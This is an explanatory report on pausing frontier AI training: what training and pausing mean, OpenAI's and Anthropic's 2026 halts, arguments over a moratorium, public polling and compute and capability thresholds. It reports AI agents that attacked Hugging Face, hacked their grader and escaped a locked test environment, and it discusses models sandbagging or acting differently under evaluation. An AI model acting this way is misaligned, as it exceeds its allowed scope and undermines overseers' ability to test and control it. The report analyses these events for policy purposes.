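# Pausing frontier AI training: making a pause public, verifiable and enforceable

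## What frontier training is and what pausing it would mean

A pause in frontier AI training is a temporary stop to building AI models more capable than those that exist. A frontier model is a general-purpose model, able to write text, program a computer, interpret images and do many other jobs, whose capability is at or near the highest yet reached. A handful of companies make such models. In the second half of 2026 two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, halted or postponed parts of their training for days or weeks, and the heads of both said the industry should slow down. The companies stopped different things on different occasions, and outsiders had to rely mostly on what the companies told them.

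### How companies make a frontier model

A model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training is the computation that sets those values. It begins with pretraining, in which the network predicts what comes next in a passage of text. An algorithm compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this many times over an enormous body of text gives the model its general knowledge and abilities. Pretraining is the longest and most expensive stage, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2024 that pretraining could take months on tens of thousands of specialised chips.

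Reinforcement learning comes next. The model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems or programming jobs, and a human rater or an automatic checker scores each attempt. Further training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This stage has become more important. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from techniques applied after pretraining and from extra computation when models are used, rather than from larger models alone. A company that stopped only pretraining could still improve its newest model.

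The company then uses the finished model internally, often before any customer sees it. Staff test it for dangerous abilities, and they may also use it to write code or produce training material for other models. In 2024 SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, claimed that Anthropic had completed a model called Claude 3.5 Opus and kept it in-house, using it to generate data and help score outputs to improve a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed that claim alongside a press report that the release had only been delayed. The last step is release, when the company sells access to the model or publishes the weights, which anyone can then download and nobody can recall.

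Every answer a user receives comes from inference, which means running a finished model. Inference doesn't change the model's weights, so a pause in training would leave today's chatbots and coding assistants in service. Training and inference are harder to separate in a data centre, because reinforcement learning includes a great deal of inference (the model has to produce attempts before they can be scored) and the Nvidia chips that fill large data centres can do both. Models could also become more capable during a pause, because developers can let a model with fixed weights use more computation on intermediate steps before it answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* credits this technique, called inference-time scaling, with particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science.

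### Compute, chips and who can train

The amount of calculation in a training run is its compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. For any run,

compute = number of chips × top speed of each chip × fraction of that speed achieved × running time.

To illustrate with round numbers, 100,000 chips running for 150 days (about 1.3 × 10^7 seconds) would perform about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in total if each had a top speed of 10^15 operations per second and ran at 40% of that speed. The assumed top speed is roughly that of an Nvidia H100, the chip analysts use as a unit when they count a mixed stock of chips in "H100-equivalents". A developer with fewer chips can reach the same total by running them for longer, but a tenth of the chips would need 1,500 days, or more than four years, and the model would be unlikely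 to be at the frontier by then.

William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips and four to six months to train its model GPT-6 Astra. He placed the run at Stargate, a data centre in Texas that covers more ground than Central Park. This is an outsider's estimate, and Fithian has a stake in it because he co-wrote a proposal for a ten-year pause that works only if runs of this size are very hard to hide. Still, the order of magnitude fits the trend from Amodei's figure of "tens of thousands" of chips two years earlier.

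Cost further limits who can train frontier models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, for chips, data and specialised staff. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the American companies most often named as frontier developers. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports Amodei as saying that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and that Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to twelve months. Fithian claimed that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI alone. The exact gap is uncertain, because both men are American and Chinese companies have reasons not to disclose how many chips they hold. But a pause at the frontier would at present have to bind a small number of companies in two countries.

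### From the 2023 letter to the slowdowns of 2026

The idea of a pause became widely known on 22 March 2023, days after OpenAI released GPT-4, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. During that time, laboratories and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. If the companies did not act quickly, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium, meaning a binding pause. The signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter had 27,565 signatures by early May and, according to Aguirre's *The Pause Letter* (2024), more than 30,000 a year after publication.

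The open letter asked for less than many readers thought. The Future of Life Institute said in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to end all AI research or withdraw products already on the market. It also conceded that people did not know what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, and suggested using the total computation in a training run as a proxy for a model's power. The letter contained no method for checking that a laboratory had stopped.

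No pause followed. Six months later, work on advanced models was going ahead as before, according to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023), although voters and governments had become more worried about AI. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of the AI company Inflection, told Axios that the letter was "virtue signaling" and had damaged its backers' credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Amodei later objected that the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones, so laboratories would have had little to do with the extra months. He thinks this has changed.

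The subject returned in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main events since then are these:

- July 2026: More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international tools for slowing automated AI development, though they did not ask for a pause, as described in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.
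- 18 August: OpenAI disclosed a two-week halt to one kind of reinforcement learning and a hold on its largest planned run.
- September: Amodei called for slower progress in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed a slower pace days later.
- 20 September: OpenAI began an 11-day stop to training its most capable models, after one of its research models had gained limited access to the internet.
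- 28 September: OpenAI held back the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra.
- 30 November: Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run and proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), and hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

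### Four things that news reports call a pause

Headlines don't distinguish between these events. In August, Heath (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had "paused frontier training efforts". OpenAI's own statement, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*, described a more limited pause that covered reinforcement learning on models intended for deployment and one large run that had not yet gone ahead.

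The mildest measure is to delay a release. For example, GPT-6.1 Astra already existed when OpenAI halted its rollout, an event listed in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. A delay keeps the model away from customers who might misuse it, but the developer can still run it internally or train its successor, and a thief can still steal its weights.

A company can also stop or postpone a single training run. Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to UA.News, Amodei said that smaller-scale research continued inside the company and that he expected it to make up some of the lost time, but by no means all. Stopping one run slows a company by less than the length of the stop, because its researchers keep learning and it can use its chips for other work.

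Stopping a class of training means setting a rule and halting everything that falls under it. OpenAI's September measure halted all training of the company's most capable models. It also went beyond training. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as having resumed both reinforcement learning and "internal inference" on 1 October. The 2023 letter proposed halting a far larger class, every run at every laboratory that would produce something stronger than GPT-4. Such a rule needs a boundary that an engineer can apply to a particular run, and defining that boundary is most of the difficulty in designing a pause.

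The broadest measure would stop all capability research, including the small experiments, new algorithms and better training data that make the next large run more productive, and the work that AI models now do on their successors. OpenAI and Anthropic did not go this far in 2026, and the Future of Life Institute had not asked for it in 2023. Such a stop would also be the hardest to observe, because a researcher using only a few dozen chips leaves little trace.

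Amodei and Altman call what they want from the industry "pacing" and reject the word "pause". Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and in November that to stop or pause AI development would be "both infeasible and undesirable". Altman also distinguished setting a pace from stopping, in posts that Exame's *Podemos perder o controle para a IA se corrida superar segurança* (2026) translated. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing more exactly as controlling when developers in a given jurisdiction produce AI above a specified level of capability. A pause is one way to do that. The term is most useful for a temporary stop to defined training activities with a stated date or condition for resuming, so a delayed release does not count as a pause.

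### Public, verifiable, enforceable

The Future of Life Institute wanted its pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and it wanted governments to step in if companies failed to act. Any pause can be tested against these three demands.

A pause is public if outsiders know what has stopped, when it stopped, and on what condition it will resume. An announcement may meet only part of this test. OpenAI restarted training on 1 October but did not disclose this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For about three weeks, anyone relying on the company's public statements would have thought the pause was still in force. Anthropic named a month for its restart and said it would wait longer if its security work had not progressed far enough, but only Anthropic can judge whether that condition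 has been met.

A pause is verifiable if outsiders can check it without taking the company's word. In late 2024, for example, the public knew only that Claude 3.5 Opus had not appeared, and could not tell whether its schedule had slipped or the model was finished and in use internally. Evidence could come from people with access to the company, and Amodei calls outside evaluators with employee-like access "the key step for *verifiability*". It could also come from records of who owns which chips and from technical checks on what those chips are doing, although Fithian, who favours such checks, says the tools are still in development. Companies that pause also have a reason to want verification. OpenAI complained in November that it had put itself at a real competitive disadvantage by pausing, without knowing whether other laboratories worked to comparable standards.

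A pause is enforceable if someone can stop a violation or make the violator lose more than it gains. Suppose a violator would gain G from a forbidden run and lose L if discovered, and the probability of discovery is p. A violator who weighs only these quantities will hold back when p × L is greater than G. With an even chance of discovery, the penalty must be more than twice the gain, and the necessary penalty rises quickly as verification weakens and p falls. If the gain is a decisive lead over every competitor, even the largest penalty may be too small. Someone must then be able to halt the run itself by cutting off its chips or power before it finishes. Frontier runs take months, which would leave time to do this. A voluntary pause by a single company has no outside enforcement, because the company itself decides when to resume training.

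## The arguments for and against a moratorium

Many prominent people who want AI to advance more slowly do not support a moratorium, meaning a pause that binds everyone it covers. Others would welcome a worldwide moratorium but oppose a pause by a single company or country.

### Who wants what

The Future of Life Institute has asked for the longest stop. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. Unlike the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter, the prohibition has no fixed term, but developers could keep improving models that fall short of superintelligence.

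In *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter of 28 July 2026, employees of frontier companies asked the US government for tools to slow automated AI development. They warned that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it and that society may need "the option to buy time", but they did not ask anyone to stop. The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 a day later, when the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. Mowshowitz also relayed an outsider's count that put the signatories at 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

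Fortune (2026) called the wording "notably careful and slightly vague". The wording allowed people who disagree about pausing to sign the same text, so a signature is evidence that someone wants a pause to be possible, but not that they want one now. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy wrote "I'm not in favor of stopping".

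Amodei wants companies to slow down now. In September he proposed that they admit outside evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, thinks the danger requires far more. Mowshowitz also wants more than Amodei, but he has not called for everyone to stop at once. Before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, he opposed forcing all laboratories to slow down, and wanted any company that failed safety requirements to stop frontier training until it met them. President Trump has resisted any slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

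### The case for stopping

The oldest argument for a pause is that developers are making models more capable faster than researchers are learning to control them. Extra time would let the researchers catch up, so developers should stop until that happens. Amodei accepts both premises but concludes only that companies should slow down. His evidence is the Hugging Face attack, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that in 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, though this forecast is untested.

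The dispute is mostly about what researchers could do during a pause. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, doubts that the work named in *Pacing the Frontier* would help. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduced, Soares dismissed human security measures as futile once AI is seriously improving itself. Someone who agrees with Amodei can set an end date for a pause. Soares thinks society needs time to avoid building such systems at all, so a year or two would not be enough.

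Decisions about a moratorium are becoming more urgent because AI is doing more of the work of AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code. Anthropic also called for a globally coordinated way to pause. If AI takes over more of the research, each generation of models could arrive sooner than the last. Governments need months or years to write rules and train inspectors, so they would have to prepare a moratorium, and perhaps impose it, before AI research is automated.

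Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, compared this process to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Whether it runs away depends on how much each generation shortens the work on the next. Suppose the next generation takes six months and every later one takes a fraction k of the time of the one before. If k is less than 1, the total time for all later generations approaches

6 ÷ (1 − k) months.

Suppose the first step up in capability takes six months and each later step takes k times as long as the one before. If k is 0.5, all the steps together take 12 months, and if k is 0.9, they take five years. If k is 1, progress continues at a steady rate. Nobody has measured k, and physical limits would eventually end the process. The share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to k, because research also requires experiments that need chips. Each step up in capability has also required several times more compute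 than the last, which raises k.

The psychologist Steven Pinker rejects this argument's premise that intelligence is a quantity one can extrapolate from animals to people to superintelligence. In his view, any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. The writer Scott Alexander replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3 and that later models will be more intelligent still, which is all Alexander's argument requires. This is a good answer to the claim that progress must stop near the human level. Pinker's point about experiments is harder to dismiss as a reason to expect slower progress, because a drug designed by an AI model must still go through trials.

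Another argument for a moratorium is that a developer who waits for a dangerous model before stopping may stop too late. A model can first show a dangerous ability after training. Delaying its release would not prevent it from escaping during internal use, so the developer has to stop before training it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares developers to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing to 50 km/h does not remove the danger, because the driver doesn't know where the edge is.

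Amodei replies that the danger depends on how companies build AI. He argues that developers can examine a model's internal workings and hold it back when something looks wrong, and he promises that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. Mowshowitz says Amodei does not explain why he expects to recognise that moment. The two sides therefore disagree about whether clear warnings will come before irreversible harm. The Hugging Face attack offers evidence for both. It was a clear warning that did little damage, but the agents responsible had escaped a locked test environment, where developers would hope to discover such behaviour safely.

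### Pausing alone and pausing together

These arguments would justify a company stopping on its own. The case for a binding moratorium also needs the premise that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which *Pacing the Frontier* states openly. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by refusing to cooperate whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated than if neither did. The numbers below are illustrative, with A's result first and higher numbers better.

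| | Company B stops | Company B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company A stops** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Company A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose two parties, A and B, each choose whether to continue or stop frontier AI training, and each receives a payoff that depends on both choices. If B stops, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by stopping. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by stopping. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both stopped. A moratorium that penalized violators by more than 1 would make stopping the better choice for both.

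Some people who work on frontier AI would not accept these numbers. Carroll fears that "no nation will win" an international race. If so, continuing alone might be worth only 2, and each company would prefer to stop if it knew that the other had stopped. Proof that the other had stopped would then be enough, without a penalty. The pressure to continue is also weaker over short periods, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed when they halted or postponed training in 2026. Altman has said that OpenAI need not wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law before it acts on safety, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*.

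People who agree about the danger disagree about whether a company should stop even if its rivals won't. Alexander opposes stopping alone, a position he named SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz summarises Alexander's reasoning in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. A global pause would be best, but it probably won't happen. Survival may then depend on careful people at the leading companies, so the world would be less safe if they quit. Alexander puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%, and thinks that relying on these people would succeed more than 90% of the time if it were done very well.

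Mowshowitz agrees that preparing for a global pause to fail makes sense. He rejects the excuse that someone else would build dangerous AI anyway, and he thinks employees who resign in protest draw attention to the risk. Oliver Habryka, another participant, found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to make AI safe with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Häggström thinks the duty to stop is unconditional. The others weigh how much a careful company contributes to safety against how much it speeds up the race, but neither has been measured well enough to settle the matter. Alexander objects only to pausing alone and would accept a pause that bound everyone.

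Governments face the same problem. If the United States stops and China does not, China will take the lead, which many American officials and executives consider worse than the risks of continuing. Trump opposes a slowdown for this reason. Amodei gives it as one of his three reasons for rejecting a pause, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The weak point is the assumption that China would keep its present speed. Chinese developers learn a great deal from American models, partly through distillation (training a model on the answers of a stronger one). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work. The estimate is based on the top American laboratories having about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones. On past trends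 this should give a lead of about 13 months, which distillation appears to halve. ChinaTalk concludes that American limits on compute or on automated research would reduce the lead but probably not eliminate it. The AI Futures Project adds that the algorithms and models China could steal would also be less advanced.

Evidence on distillation is scarce, and ChinaTalk's conclusion is about slowing down, not stopping. If American companies stopped completely, then on these figures Chinese companies would reach today's frontier in about seven months with copying as useful as it is now, or in about 13 months without its help. The United States could probably pause alone for six months and stay ahead, but not for several years.

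A pause that bound China would remove this objection, and with it the reason Trump gives, but he might still not agree to one. According to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the American and Chinese governments have both refused to slow AI through regulation. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China would reject any deal that kept it permanently in second place.

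### Objections that remain if everyone pauses

Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included all relevant parties. Mowshowitz presumes he would not, because Amodei's two other reasons for opposing a pause would still apply: AI has great benefits, and Amodei believes companies can build it safely.

Amodei expects that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If stronger models would bring cures sooner, a pause would lead to more deaths. It would also hurt investors, because roughly 40% of the stock market is linked to expectations about AI, according to Axios. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, researchers who propose replacing training chips with chips that can only run approved models reply that countries would keep the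 economic benefits of the models they already have. That would protect today's uses of AI, but it wouldn't help patients whose cures depend on models that don't exist yet.

About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the 8 billion now alive. If advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths, which is a very generous assumption, then delaying it by a year would lead to as many expected deaths among people alive today as a 0.75% chance of human extinction. By this rough calculation, a one-year pause would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Alexander puts the danger at 25%, so by his estimate the pause would need to remove only about a thirty-third of it. Someone who thinks the danger is close to zero, or that a pause would not reduce it, should oppose even a universal pause. The case for a pause therefore depends less on the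 size of the medical benefits than on whether the extra time would make AI safer.

Other opponents fear the authority that would run a moratorium. A worldwide ban needs an institution with the power to forbid research and inspect computers, and that institution could abuse its power or never lift the ban. Viemccoy vowed not to accept "endless unachievable gates". Mowshowitz reports that many critics speak of "international tyranny" at the first mention of cooperation. The objection is stronger if a pause binds everyone, because nobody could escape the authority by moving abroad.

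A related worry is that a pause would protect the leading companies. That depends on the rule: a ban only on models stronger than today's best would let smaller companies catch up, while cutting off the supply of training chips would preserve the leaders' advantage. Continued development could also concentrate power, since only a few companies can pay for frontier training. The relevant comparison is between the power a regulator would have during a pause and the power the winning company or state would have without one, and supporters and opponents of a moratorium judge it very differently.

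Safety researchers may also need the models that a moratorium would forbid. Some problems, such as skilled deception, appear only in sufficiently capable models, so a pause now could prevent researchers from studying the problems of the next generation. Amodei compared safety research on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Alexander's fallback plan also relies on AI eventually doing much of the safety research. The reply is that a training pause leaves existing models available, and Amodei says that researchers still have plenty to learn from them. This objection counts more against a very long pause than a short one. During a long pause, researchers might exhaust what current models can teach them, while unused chips accumulated and made a sudden jump possible when training resumed.

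Amodei proposes instead to manage the risk by slowing down. The premises are that careful work can make the risk very small, that a moderate delay provides enough time for that work, and that developers will notice if the work is failing. As a first step, Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require everyone to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days.

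Häggström calculated how much delay Anthropic's promised 14-day wait would add. He assumed that six more generations of Claude remain before people can no longer stop the process, and that all progress halts during each wait, which gives a total of 6 × 14 = 84 days. With the proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, the same calculation gives 360 to 540 days, close to the lower end of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for. Both totals are probably too high, since human researchers and older models would keep working during each wait. Anthropic's promise is therefore small by Amodei's own standard, though the legal minimum comes closer. Neither would satisfy Häggström, who does not believe that a safe speed is known.

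### What the American public wants

A survey published in October 2026 by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research found that 64% of US adults described the speed of AI development as "too fast", 27% as "about right" and 8% as "too slow". About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans chose "too fast". Roughly 8 in 10 adults said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China, the Los Angeles Times reports.

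These answers show concern about speed, not support for a moratorium, which isn't mentioned in the published results. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* describes an earlier poll that did ask about a pause. In the summer of 2025, 67% of 1,509 adults favoured a temporary pause on developing AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. Another 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure. The question mentioned that some experts had proposed the pause but did not mention a cost or a rival country, which probably raised support.

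When pollsters mention China, the answers depend on the choice they offer. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development and 2 in 10 preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) describes a September survey of 2,051 adults in which very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most wanted to slow it down, but most also thought that the United States must develop it faster than China. Both are possible only if China slows down too, or if the United States is far enough ahead to lose some of its lead.

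Many people also want a slowdown for reasons largely unrelated to losing control of AI. josefely (2026) reports in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that many acquaintances who know little about AI safety support a slowdown because they fear for their jobs. A training pause would help them less than they may expect, because companies could keep replacing workers with existing models.

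## Deciding what must stop

A company that pauses has to tell its engineers which work to stop, and a government that orders a pause has to define that work in law. Either could restrict the computation used in a training run, the abilities of the resulting model, the later training that improves it, the use of new models in AI research, or AI research itself.

| What the rule restricts | What someone must measure | Who can measure it | How it fails |
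|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP in a run | The developer exactly; inspectors roughly, from chips and time | Developers split runs or find methods that need less compute |
| Capability | Scores on agreed tests | The developer, or outside testers with access to the model | Tests become too easy, or the model underperforms on them |
| Post-training | FLOP added to an existing model | Mostly the developer | Developers relabel it as product maintenance |
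| New models in AI research | Which jobs used the model, and why | The developer, or an evaluator who reads its logs | Capability work passes as safety work |
| Research | What researchers are working on | Colleagues and inspectors inside the company | Small experiments leave little trace |

### Training compute

Compute is the easiest of these to check from outside, because it depends on physical things: chips, their speed and the time they run. An inspector who wants to know how large an operation a given limit would allow can convert it into chip-days, where one chip-day is one chip running for one day:

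chip-days = FLOP ÷ (each chip's FLOP per second × utilisation × 86,400).

Utilisation is the fraction of their top speed that the chips achieve, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. As of September 2025, the largest training run for which the research institute Epoch AI had published an estimate took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. On chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation, such a run takes about 14.5 million chip-days, or 145 days on 100,000 chips. No comparable estimate appears to be public for the closed models of 2026. Fithian's guess of more than 100,000 chips for four to six months would imply at least 4 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP at the same chip speed and utilisation, and more with newer chips.

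Three laws already use compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both use 10^26. The same formula turns these numbers into machines:

| Training compute | Chip-days | Days on 100,000 chips | Days on 10,000 chips |
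|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Epoch's largest estimate) | 14.5 million | 145 | 1,447 |
| 10^26 FLOP (California, New York) | 2.9 million | 29 | 289 |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU) | 290,000 | 2.9 | 29 |

In all three places, a developer that crosses these thresholds may continue training but takes on legal duties. In the EU the developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The American laws require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

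A threshold for duties such as reporting can be crude, because setting it too low leads at worst to an unnecessary report, while a ban at the same level would stop harmless projects. Duties can also exempt companies that a ban would have to cover. Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026, which The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* summarises, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Those exemptions are reasonable for such duties, but in a pause they would let a new company with no revenue train a frontier model on borrowed chips.

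A compute limit must also define what counts as a single run. Otherwise a developer could stop just below the limit, save the weights and continue the next day under another name. California's law deals with this by adding the compute of later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run. Drafters would still have to decide whether to count the compute a strong model uses to write training material for a weaker one. Inspectors who estimate compute from chip-days may also be unsure which number format a run used, and an H100 performs roughly twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. With 8-bit numbers, the run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP might need only about 7 million chip-days.

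Any fixed compute limit also weakens as better algorithms produce the same abilities with less compute, so Anthropic wants to review its proposed criteria every year and eventually replace compute with capability. Anthropic's own recent progress supports this concern. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and concluded in November that its models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR considers this figure very uncertain. A compute cap would still slow Anthropic down, because some of its progress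 comes from compute, but it would only indirectly affect the sources of progress that have sped up.

### Measured capability

A capability threshold addresses the danger more directly. Anthropic's June framework names four risks for developers to test for: biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development. Amodei's November principles, as reported by Mynavi News, go further and would let a government authority block the training or deployment of a model that reached a specified capability without matching safety and security measures. Developers would also have to assess risks when they begin training a frontier model and when they begin using it internally.

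Turning an ability into a number is difficult. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR's original estimate for this late-2025 model was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%. A rule against models with a time horizon above one hour would therefore have banned or allowed it depending on the success rate the drafters chose. The statistical range was also wide, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data.

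Tests go out of date quickly. Karnofsky (2025) observed in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that durable benchmarks had become hard to create, because models kept matching human experts sooner than expected. A pause lasting years would need new tests, and whoever wrote them would in effect set the limit.

A capability limit would also give developers a reason to want low scores. They normally want high scores, which help sell their models, but under a limit a low score would let them continue training. They could test a model without the tools or extra training that bring out its full ability. A model might also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. Outside testers would need enough access to train and prompt the model themselves. Because a model can't be tested before it exists, a developer would have to stop at intervals during a training run and test saved copies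 to avoid overshooting the limit.

Companies have used capability thresholds in their own safety policies for several years, with mixed results. Anthropic conceded in a review of its policy that the policy had not created a consensus about how much risk particular models pose, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, based on METR's November report, that the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research had already been crossed, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Even METR's full access would not settle such a dispute, because its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ranges from 1.3 to 3 times. A rule that took effect when progress doubled might or might not apply.

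Drafters tend to leave defining what must stop until last. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), reviewers of an OpenAI policy proposal found that its provisions for overriding state laws were far more fully specified than its measurement methods or threshold definitions. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), Barnett, Scher and Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute saw no technological hurdle to defining compute thresholds but expected capability thresholds to take significant effort.

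### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed basing capability thresholds on perplexity alongside other evaluations. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had made the technical case in the company's essay *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which A News dates to 22 November.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not trained on. A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the whole test, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to that average. Lower values mean better predictions.

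Suppose a model gives the four correct tokens in a test probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The values of −ln p are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average, the log-perplexity, is 1.04, which gives a perplexity of 2.8. The model's uncertainty is about the same as in a choice between 2.8 equally likely tokens. A better model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/2 has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

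On OpenAI's main test, GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability its models typically assign to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76, and would reach 50% in the range that concerns him.

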